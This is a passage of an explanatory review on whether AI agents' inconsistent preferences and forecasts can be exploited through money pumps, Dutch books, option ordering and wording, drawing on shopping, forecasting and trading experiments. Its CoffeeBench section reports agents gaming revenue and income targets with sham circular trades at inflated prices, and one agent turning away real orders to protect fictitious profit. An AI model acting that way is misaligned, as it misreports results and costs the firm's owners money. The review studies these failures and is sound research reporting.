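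Economists have used the same formula to model people's choices since the 1970s. In their version, the chooser adds a random amount to the utility of each option and takes the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the odds are the ones above, with utilities in place of scores. Economists see only people's choices and have to infer the utilities. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores in seven models whose weights are public, but for five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated calls.

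The formula alone doesn't make a model consistent. Scores are numbers, so the options within one prompt always have a definite order, but another prompt may produce another order. Five of the six tests look at how the scores for the options relate to each other or change between prompts, and the other checks whether the model answers the question at all:

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores of the twelve models (1 is perfect) |
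|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favors A over C if it favors A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
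| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest on transitivity, ranking about one triple in seven in a circle. The other eleven models scored at least 0.957. Haiku's probabilities came from a limited number of sampled answers, so noise may have produced some of its cycles.

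The reflexivity scores are much lower. Nine models averaged less than 0.1, which means one letter got more than 95 percent of the probability even though both letters stood for the same portfolio.

Even sensible people can have good reason to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) gives the classic example of commuters choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding a blue bus draws riders from the red bus but hardly any from the car, so the odds between the car and the red bus change. Adding a portfolio that is worse than two others on both return and risk gives no good reason for the odds between those two to change, yet they changed in every model. They changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4, which had the lowest score (0.122), and by about 17 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1, which had the highest (0.920).

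### Where a choice flips

A change in the odds may not change the choice. If a model favors one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, a shift by a factor of 15 against it still leaves odds of about 67 to 1 in its favor. If the model favors it by only 2 to 1, the same shift makes the odds more than 7 to 1 against it. So if the menu affects only the strength of a preference, a trader can reverse the choice only when the agent is already nearly indifferent. Such an agent will pay little for an exchange, so the trader's gain should be small.

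Buchanan and Foster checked the first half of this argument by showing the seven public models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counting how often a model picked the same position twice. The models never did this in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did it in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent where the two portfolios were about equally good by the paper's estimate of the model's own preferences. Buchanan and Foster write elsewhere that position matters only between identical portfolios and so costs nothing. The 14 percent figure contradicts that, because those portfolios differed in both return and risk.

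Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity after averaging the scores from both orders, which removes the effect of position. An agent that sees each offer once gets no such correction, so someone who controls the order may be able to make it switch back and forth between two options.

In most shopping experiments, position matters when little else separates the options. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents built on 17 models view two products in an online shop and put one in the cart. With ordinary pairs, the viewing order had a statistically clear effect on four models. That number rose to 13 when the products had the same rating, and stayed at 13 when the prices matched as well. Most but not all of these models favored the product they had viewed second, so a trader would have to know which model it was facing. The estimates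 for ordinary pairs were also noisier, which hides some effects. GPT-4.1 Nano, however, favored the first product by about 90 percentage points in every condition, whether or not the ratings or prices matched.

Models' judgments of text can also depend on the order in which they see the options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed between 24 and 53 percent of the verdicts.

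### What first place is worth in money

A model is "nearly indifferent" when its scores for two options are close, but a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in money. Buchanan and Foster's estimates for the seven public models give the extra return needed to offset a bad position, calculated as the effect of position divided by the weight on expected return. It is about 0.4 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.5 for the smaller Llama 3.1, on menus where returns ran from 2 to 18 percent. Llama's figure is high because the model hardly responds to returns. An extra 4.5 points of return moves an even choice only to about 54 to 46, so position has little effect on Llama's answers when it picks at random with the formula's probabilities. Position matters much more if the agent always takes the option with the higher score.

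In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such effects directly in money. They showed models two equivalent products, such as two pairs of headphones, and raised the price of one until the models chose it only half the time. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price to the models that were highly sensitive to price. It was worth 14 percent to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent to Amazon's Nova Micro and the smaller Llama 3.1, which were largely insensitive to price.

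Wording could raise the price a model would accept by more than position did. One product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would pay about 22 percent more for the first, Claude Sonnet about 8 percent more, and Llama 3.3 70B no more. How often a model picks a product at equal prices is a poor predictor of how much extra it will pay. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the favorably worded product 72 percent of the time and a product marked as nearly sold out 95 percent of the time, but it gave up the nearly sold-out product once it cost 1.6 percent more.

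The largest estimates come from an experiment with a bigger menu. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page with eight products in two rows and randomly varied the products' positions and prices. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17 percent increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products differed in brand, rating and reviews, so price mattered less than it does between two identical items. The agents may also have compared eight products less carefully than two.

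So the argument that gains will be small holds for models that are highly sensitive to price when comparing two similar products. It fails for models that aren't, and the results for GPT-4o suggest that it can fail even for a price-sensitive model if the trader also writes the product descriptions. All these shopping experiments used models that their developers have since replaced.

### Whether small trades add up

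A trader can use money to make any two options nearly equal in value to an agent, so the trader doesn't have to find options between which the agent is already indifferent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent values A at $10 more than B, and that listing either option first adds $3 to its value. The agent holds B.

1. The trader lists A first and charges $13 to exchange B for A.
2. The trader then lists B first and offers B and $7 in exchange for A.

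Each offer is just good enough to accept, and the agent ends up with B again and $6 less. The trader's profit is twice the value the agent gives to first place. The $10 doesn't affect the profit, so the trader can do this even when the agent strongly prefers one item to the other.

At Buecheler and colleagues' upper figure for price-conscious models, a round with $100 headphones would bring in at most $6.40, and shipping them back and forth would probably cost more. Gift cards or financial assets cost almost nothing to exchange, and a hundred rounds at $6 would take $600 from the agent. But the agent would have to agree to every exchange without noticing the previous ones, and the position of the options would have to affect its choice as much when one of them is to keep what it has. None of these experiments tested that. An agent that tends to keep what it holds would refuse both offers.

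A patient trader can also repeat a bad offer until the agent accepts it by mistake, as long as refusals cost the trader nothing. On Buchanan and Foster's menus where one portfolio was plainly better, the average gap between the scores was 6.1, which gives odds of about 450 to 1. A model that draws its answer at random with those odds will take the worse portfolio about once in 450 calls. The developer can prevent this by having the agent always take the option with the higher score, or by limiting how often anyone may repeat an offer.

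It may be easier to overcharge many agents once than to pump one agent repeatedly. A shop that lists its most expensive headphones first could charge each price-conscious agent up to 3 percent more, without any agent having to trade anything back. This is an ordinary overpayment, and each agent would lose little.

Telling a model to ignore position does little good. When Allouah and colleagues tried it, agents still favored options at the top, even when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position relative to the weight on expected return grew in all four, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. They did reduce the effect in one of the Llama models by fine-tuning it.

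An agent can protect itself against the effect of option order by considering each offer in both orders and trading only if its answers agree. This check requires a second call. It would have stopped the two-step trade above, because the agent would have refused both offers once it saw the options reversed. It does not protect against a seller who chooses the wording, because the favorable sentence stays with the product in either order.

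## Betting against a language model's stated probabilities

A probability can also serve as a price, as in the earlier bets on two horses. An agent that gives an event a 40 percent chance should consider 40 cents a fair price to buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. In theory, then, the agent has no gap between its buying and selling prices like the one that often made it hard for the trader to profit from gambles and hotel rooms. An agent can also value a hotel room however it likes, but its probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one.

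In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a finite set of probabilities doesn't fit a single distribution over the possible outcomes, a trader can build a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that makes the trader money whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theorem to test language models. Researchers can run the test without waiting to see which events happen, and a model that passes will also pass any other test of coherence on the same answers.

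### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. Suppose a model gives event *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and a trader buys *b*ᵢ contracts on it at that price (a negative number means that the trader sells). Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j*, and 0 otherwise. Under outcome *j*, the trader gains

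Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The arbitrage profit is the largest gain the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome, when the total size of the bets, Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ|, is at most one contract. Without that limit, the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding the best bets is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a 40.00 percent chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0, a 38.33 percent chance that it would fall between 0 and 1, and an 81.67 percent chance that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 78.33 percent. The trader therefore makes three bets:

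1. Buy a third of a contract on the range from −1 to 0, for 13.33 cents.
2. Buy a third of a contract on the range from 0 to 1, for 12.78 cents.
3. Sell a third of a contract on the range from −1 to 1, for 27.22 cents.

The trader has taken in 1.11 cents more than they paid out. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the first two bets pays them 33.33 cents, and they owe the same amount on the third. If it falls outside that range, nobody owes anything. Either way the trader keeps the 1.11 cents, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0111.

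The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 1.11 percentage points each and lowering the third by 1.11 would make them coherent, and no smaller changes would be enough. Andrews and Sarkar show that, for any set of events, the arbitrage profit equals the smallest margin within which one coherent forecast can match every answer.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

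Each stock-day in the experiment paired a stock with a trading day between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, can be combined into 14 events. The models answered each question in a separate session and were always told that they were probabilistic forecasters. Andrews recommends fixing a role like this, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should be consistent across roles. With all its variations, the experiment took 365,100 queries.

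GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. A model that answered 50 percent to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because a trader could sell a quarter of a contract on each of the four basic ranges, collect 50 cents and pay out 25.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, where lower is better. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow.

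GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, beat much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so part of the ranking may reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

### Coffee, headlines and a phone battery

Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes a model incoherent. Random variation in its answers explained little of the incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question 95 percent of the time, and averaging the repetitions made it only slightly more coherent.

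More information sometimes made the model less coherent. Telling it how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range helped, but instructing it to count them itself made it much less coherent, probably because it didn't always count correctly. Naming the company increased the arbitrage profit a little, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. A headline may justify changing the forecasts, but it doesn't justify contradictions between them. These may arise because the model reads the same headline in 14 separate sessions and can weigh it differently each time.

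In another variation, the person asking for the forecast added a short, irrelevant note, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less coherent, and irrelevant context could raise the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The most harmful notes were an expression of optimism about the stock and a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

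A small bias would be enough to do this. Suppose a model starts from coherent probabilities but moves every answer 5 percent of the way toward 70 percent. Its probabilities for the four basic ranges then add up to 1.09 instead of 1. A trader who sells a quarter of a contract on each range makes about 0.02, roughly ten times what GPT-OSS-120B lost without any note. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test whether the notes worked this way. They also attached the same note to all 14 questions, but a trader who writes the questions could choose the most profitable note for each.

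The trader could make more profit when the questions included some that linked several events. Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely anyway, because extra bets can never reduce the best possible profit. But when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed, they still found more incoherence with closely related events than with loosely related ones.

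By contrast, the model's answers were more coherent when a single query asked about both an event and its opposite, and asking about all 14 events at once left almost no incoherence beyond rounding errors.

### One event under two descriptions

The stock questions used fixed wording for each range, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether describing the same event in different words changes a model's probability. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 percent chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and a 10 percent chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". If the model traded at those probabilities, a trader could buy a $1 contract on the first wording for 3 cents, sell one on the second for 10, and keep 7 cents whatever happened. The direction of this framing effect varied between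 models. Gemma 4 31B gave 20 percent for the first wording and 10 percent for the second, so the trader would have to reverse the bets.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, and whether a harder condition ever got a higher probability than an easier one. Gemini, for example, gave an 80 percent chance that Nvidia's stock would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90 percent chance that it would close below $140, although any price below $140 is also below $150. They tested three models on ten scenarios of each of the three kinds. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every model and kind of scenario. When they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

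The rates for separate chats are probably too high, since Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a contradiction, however small. Size matters if each bet costs something, although they argue that it doesn't because a trader can multiply the bets. Some of their paired questions also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the older model Qwen 2.5 didn't contradict itself by answering 70 percent to the first and 60 percent to the second.

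Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how large the contradictions were by treating the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market. Each trade moves the price against the trader, which limits the profit even without a cap on the bets. Suppose a model gives 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. A trader can push the two prices down to about 45 and 55 cents and earn roughly 1 cent for each dollar the market's operator has put at risk. Probabilities of 89 and 1 percent also miss the correct total by 10 points, but they would earn the trader more than 5 cents per dollar, because errors near 0 or 100 percent count for more in this market.

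Paleka and colleagues counted a contradiction only if a bettor would earn at least 1 cent from it. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1-mini contradicted itself by that standard on 56 percent of paraphrases and 58 percent of pairs of opposites, but on only 27 percent of pairs where one event implied the other. Of their ten checks, the one that best predicted accuracy was whether the chance of two events both happening equaled the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Failures on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. All the models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

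Changing the format of a question can matter as much as changing its wording. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) put the same statements to four small models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Betting one format against the other would have earned an average of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model. The models looked far more coherent within a single format, partly because the larger ones gave almost every statement a probability near 0 or 1.

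A firm that divides a forecast among several agents can run into the same problem. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) describes four specialist agents that each estimated the chance that a different type of company would have the largest stock market debut of any US AI startup in 2026. The four types covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 250 percent. In 20 forecasts like this, Kotawala then showed each specialist the other possibilities and the other specialists' estimates. This reduced the average distance from a coherent forecast by about 40 percent but never removed the inconsistency, so it helped less than showing the related questions to a single agent that answers them all.

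### What a fee or a spread would leave

Nobody can trade on the forecasts in these experiments, and Andrews and Sarkar say that the profits they report measure incoherence and are not financial returns. But these profits show how much a trader could make if a firm let its model offer bets at these odds.

The bets in the linear program add up to one contract, so a fee of 1 cent per contract would reduce the trader's guaranteed profit by exactly 1 cent. GPT-OSS-120B would lose only 0.2 cents on average before the fee. The trader's arbitrage profit against it was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least half a cent on 15 and at least 1 cent on 6, so the fee would eliminate the guaranteed profit on almost all of them. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the trader would still keep about 19 of the 20 cents.

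A gap between buying and selling odds has the same effect. Dragonevskiy restates the classical result that a trader can build a Dutch book against such odds exactly when no coherent forecast fits inside every gap. The arbitrage profit is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so an agent is safe if it buys that far below its stated probability and sells that far above it. GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of 0.2 cents on an average day, which would hardly deter an honest customer. Mistral Small 3.2 would need 20 cents, so it would buy a contract on an event it considers 50% likely for 30 cents and sell one for 70, and few people would want to trade with it at those prices.

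The trader may also have to wait for the money. Gemini gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55 percent chance that a non-Democrat would. If a trader had to put up full security for each sale, selling both contracts would tie up 95 cents until the election to make 5 cents. That is a return of about 2.6 percent a year, which a savings account might match.

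A firm can remove most of the profit by having the model price all the events in one query. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly coherent when it did this. But a firm can't list every event that a customer might ask about. Four ranges on each of four days give 256 possible outcomes, and the number of events that can be built from them has 78 digits. A more practical approach would be to ask the model only for the probabilities of the separate outcomes, scale them to add up to one, and add them together to get the probability of any other event. Kotawala's method instead replaces inconsistent answers with the nearest coherent ones, which takes about a millisecond and no further queries. Developers can also train models to be more coherent, and Andrews cites several studies in which this was done.

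Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to related questions until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. A trader might therefore look for a different contradiction to exploit.

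The model might also refuse to bet at its own odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's stated probabilities are informative about what it believes, but that its actions don't always follow from those probabilities and its instructions. The level of confidence at which weaker models act also changes when the same decision is framed differently. So a model that says 60 percent may turn down a contract at 60 cents, just as people who put a high price on a $-bet often won't buy it at that price.

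A model that bets on its probabilities may still never post its own odds. An agent on a prediction market can accept the market's prices, and if those prices are coherent, no set of trades at them can lose money under every outcome. Suppose the model from the first example can trade at 41 cents on the range from −1 to 0, 39 cents on the range from 0 to 1, and 80 cents on both together. By its own probabilities, it should sell the first two contracts and buy the third. It collects 80 cents for the first two and pays 80 cents for the third. The third contract then pays it whatever it owes on the first two, so it loses only its trading fees. Competition between traders gave much the same protection to people whose preferences changed over time.

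Such an agent can still lose money on average because its forecasts are inaccurate. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction models, though not chat models, whose current forecast differs from the average forecast they expect to make after learning more. If the difference is *d*, a trader can be sure of taking at most *d*/(1 + *d*) of the agent's wealth. For an agent that gives a probability of 60 percent today but expects to give 65 percent on average tomorrow, the limit is 4.8 percent. But when Reason and colleagues looked at the decisions such models make, the harm from the inconsistency depended mainly on how accurate the models were.

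The firm may also lose money by using the numbers itself. Kotawala considered a bettor who divides a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to the agents' inconsistent forecasts. Correcting the forecasts first would have raised the typical payoff by about 12 percent per bet. The gain was only about 0.6 percent for bettors whose rules already made the forecasts coherent.

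## What happens when AI agents trade with people and with each other

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether inconsistent preferences cost an AI agent money. The experimenter would have to give the agent a budget, a record of its past trades and the freedom to refuse, and then offer it a money pump, which is a losing series of trades based on its own answers about what it prefers. Some researchers have worked out, only on paper, how a money pump would take a language model's money. Others have let AI agents trade for weeks, sometimes with real money, but they weren't trying to build money pumps.

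### Money pumps on paper

The abstract of *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) mentions no trades, although Andrews credits the paper with observing that models' incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences are directly exploitable. The abstract cites earlier evidence that models are inconsistent, warns that this is becoming a safety problem as models take on jobs such as negotiation, and proposes a "rationality layer" to fix it. The layer samples the model's answers and treats them as votes. For preferences, it records which option wins each pair, divides the options into groups to best fit those results, and repeats this within each group.

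The philosopher Simon Goldstein had argued that models can't avoid the problem. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, starts from the fact that a language model answers a question by predicting the next word. Suppose the model is unsure how to rank three options, and its probabilities for the next word reflect that uncertainty:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 40% |
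| B, then C, then A | 20% |
| C, then A, then B | 20% |
| C, then B, then A | 20% |

If the model always gives the most probable answer, it will choose A over B, because the rankings that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 60 percent. It will also choose B over C and C over A, because the rankings that support each of those choices also total 60 percent. The model's choices are therefore circular even though none of the four rankings is, just as majority votes can go in a circle when every voter has a consistent ranking. Goldstein concludes that the model would pay a small price for each swap.

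The probabilities in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. If a model assigns more than half the probability to one ranking, that ranking decides every pair and the circle disappears. Goldstein expects models to be less certain than that, but Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in eleven of their twelve models. The example also creates a difficulty for the rationality layer. All three majorities are the same size, so a rule based only on majorities would have to break the tie arbitrarily. An arbitrary choice would still stop the money pump, because any fixed ranking is enough to stop it.

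A more serious limit is that Goldstein's argument applies only to models that answer each question separately. If the model can see its earlier answers, it could in principle make the next one fit. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which a person sticks to an earlier decision even when their preferences at the time pull the other way. So the argument doesn't cover an agent that remembers its trades, which is the case that matters most in practice. The same limit affects Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI, because an AI capable of being dangerous would probably keep a record of its trades.

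Other claims that models are exploitable also come from their answers. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) inferred that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books from its failure to recognize that certain sentences meant the same thing. Dragonevskiy points out that the bettor in Andrews's proposed tests is only a variable in a linear program.

Puutio and Do tested the "sequential rationality" of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each does better by betraying the other. They counted it as a violation when a model cooperated in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. Their audit collected 1,600 answers and found violations in 32 percent of cases on this measure, about as often as for framing effects (33 percent) and for the independence axiom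 (36 percent). A model that cooperates in the last round gives up some points, but it may simply be generous. Puutio and Do did not offer the models a cycle of trades.

### The shop that couldn't say no

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. It could search the web, set prices, chat with customers and, according to the programmer Willison's *Project Vend*, keep notes. It could therefore refuse a bad deal and write down what had happened.

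Claudius lost money anyway. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and talked it into giving discounts. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

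These losses resemble a money pump only in that they repeated. To run a money pump, a customer who bought a cube below cost would have to sell it back to the shop for more than they paid and then buy it again, but Claudius was supposed to buy its stock from wholesalers. The missed sale made no money for anyone.

By December 2025 the shop was profitable. The Decoder attributes this to better models, better tools and more bureaucracy, but says the agent could still be manipulated and was prone to legal mistakes. Nobody had tried to make its preferences more consistent. Anthropic changed the models and the procedures together, so it is hard to tell how much each helped. But a shopkeeper that has to look up an item's cost before quoting a price can avoid many losses even if its preferences are inconsistent.

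### Losing a few dollars to a better negotiator

Anthropic next put agents on both sides of the trade in *Project Deal*, where Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week in a marketplace like Craigslist. The marketplace had four parallel versions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two, and the other two randomly mixed it with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one version counted, and the employees learned afterwards which one. No human approved the deals while the market was running.

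VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents made 186 deals for 69 people, worth just over $4,000 in total, or a little under $22 each. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less, so having the weaker agent cost the person it represented roughly a tenth of the price. The participants didn't clearly notice the disadvantage.

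An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money by negotiating badly. Suppose an agent values a bicycle at $60, however anyone asks, and buys it for $58 when a better negotiator would have paid $50. Its principal pays $8 more than necessary, even though the agent's preferences are coherent.

Agents can also lose by settling too early. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, agents buying on behalf of customers strongly favored the first proposal they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from responding quickly as from offering better quality. This is closer to an inconsistency, because the same two offers can lead to different purchases depending on which arrives first, much as listing a product at the top of a page affects what people buy. But an agent stops shopping once it has bought dinner from the fastest restaurant,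 so the restaurant has no chance to buy the dinner back and sell it again.

Persuasion is harder to classify. An agent might refuse a discount to a customer who asks plainly but grant it to one who adds a sad story. This may be a framing effect, or it may be a reasonable response to new information if the agent cares about the customer and believes the story. If the story is false, the agent loses money because it was deceived, and an agent with consistent preferences could lose just as much by believing the same lie. To distinguish framing effects from responses to new information, researchers would have to vary the wording of a request without adding any facts.

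### Markets in which agents kept records

Language models did reasonably well in a standard laboratory market. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent 100 units of cash and four shares to trade over 30 periods. Each period, cash earned 5 percent interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back each share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout. The agents wrote notes for their later selves so they could learn from earlier trades.

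Human traders in this kind of market often bid the price far above 14 before it crashes. In markets of 20 identical agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, while GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, though much smaller ones than people did. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, a difference of about 3 percent. By simple arithmetic, an agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average, so even Grok-2 lost less than 1 percent on average by trading.

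These agents could refuse trades, remember earlier ones and lose simulated money. But they all traded in the same public market, and none had studied another's inconsistencies. Everyone traded at the same share price in each period, so a trader couldn't buy from an agent at one price and immediately sell back to it at another.

A later simulation, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), gave agents far more freedom. An AI agent with $7,000 in simulated cash ran each of six firms in the coffee trade: two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Any firm could trade with any other at whatever price they agreed on. The simulation lasted 90 days, and the agents could consult their past actions and write their own notes and software. Eight models took turns running one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

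As the roaster, Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. A simple program following fixed rules made $3,163, more than three of the eight models did. The weaker models mostly sold too cheaply or paid too much. Gemini kept 8 percent of its revenue after paying for the goods it sold, compared with 52 percent for Sonnet.

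Sonnet bought coffee beans cheaply by offering the farms 15 percent less than they asked, on average. The farms often refused, but they gradually lowered their asking prices, and Sonnet ended up paying about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's savings as largely a transfer from the farms. Sonnet also ran the farms, at a lower reasoning setting, so the same model gained as the buyer and lost as the seller. The farms had only two roasters to sell to, which would have put even a perfectly consistent seller in a weak position.

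### Coffee that went round in a circle

The same simulation produced trades that look much more like a money pump. Sugiura and colleagues ran a 30-day version in which they told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced, and said nothing else mattered. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that each sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue and still have 30 kilograms of coffee. Payment wasn't due for 90 days, long after the simulation ended.

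Whether the trade went ahead depended on the model running the other roaster. In a second version, the target was $8,000 in net income, and the researchers tried it with and without an accounting rule that wrote down overpriced stock at the end. The table shows how many of three runs contained a circular trade at an inflated price:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no write-down | Income target, with write-down |
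|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a money pump, the goods return to where they started and one side loses money. Here both sides charged the same price, so neither took money from the other, and both got what they had been told to want. Cyclic preferences don't explain the trades, because an agent that ranks every outcome by recorded revenue has transitive preferences and will still accept this offer every time. When the roasters' only goal was to maximize net income over 90 days, none of the eight models traded with its rival.

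The firms' owners could still lose money. In one run with the income target, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. One of them then turned away orders from both retailers, because roasting more coffee would have used up the overpriced kilogram first and erased the fictitious profit from its accounts. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, ended the inflated trades. The agents then looked for legitimate ways to reach the target, such as selling below cost, which can also leave the owner poorer.

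An agent can cost its principal money by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. This problem would not show up in a test for cyclic preferences or be solved by making the agent's preferences more coherent.

### Do agents act on the preferences they state?

A money pump built from a model's answers works only if the model acts on those answers. Andrews also notes that models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their choices. Claudius agreed that the discounts were a bad idea but kept giving them.

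Goldstein doubts that a model's answers to questions about bets reveal what it values. In one of Goldstein's thought experiments, a person is trapped inside a language model and can control only the probabilities of its next words. The model will accept losing bets in an imaginary casino, but the person may not care about casino money and may even use the bets to spell out a call for help. The problem remains even without a hidden person, because a model that prices a gamble at $8 in a questionnaire has nothing at stake and may behave differently when it has a budget and instructions to make a profit.

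The coffee trades show how much instructions can matter. GPT-6 Astra left its rival alone when it was maximizing net income, proposed sham sales when it had a revenue target, and gave them up after one sentence about auditing. A trader who had measured the model's preferences without these instructions would have struggled to predict this behavior. A principal can't rely on such measurements either, because a model that gives consistent answers in a test may still make bad trades once it has a target and a persistent customer.

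Stated preferences may still be useful to a trader. Agents that shop online do act differently when a product moves up the page. But the evidence for the best-documented inconsistency, the conflict between choices and prices, all comes from questions about hypothetical bets. We don't know whether an agent with money to spend would show the same conflict.

### How an agent differs from a human target

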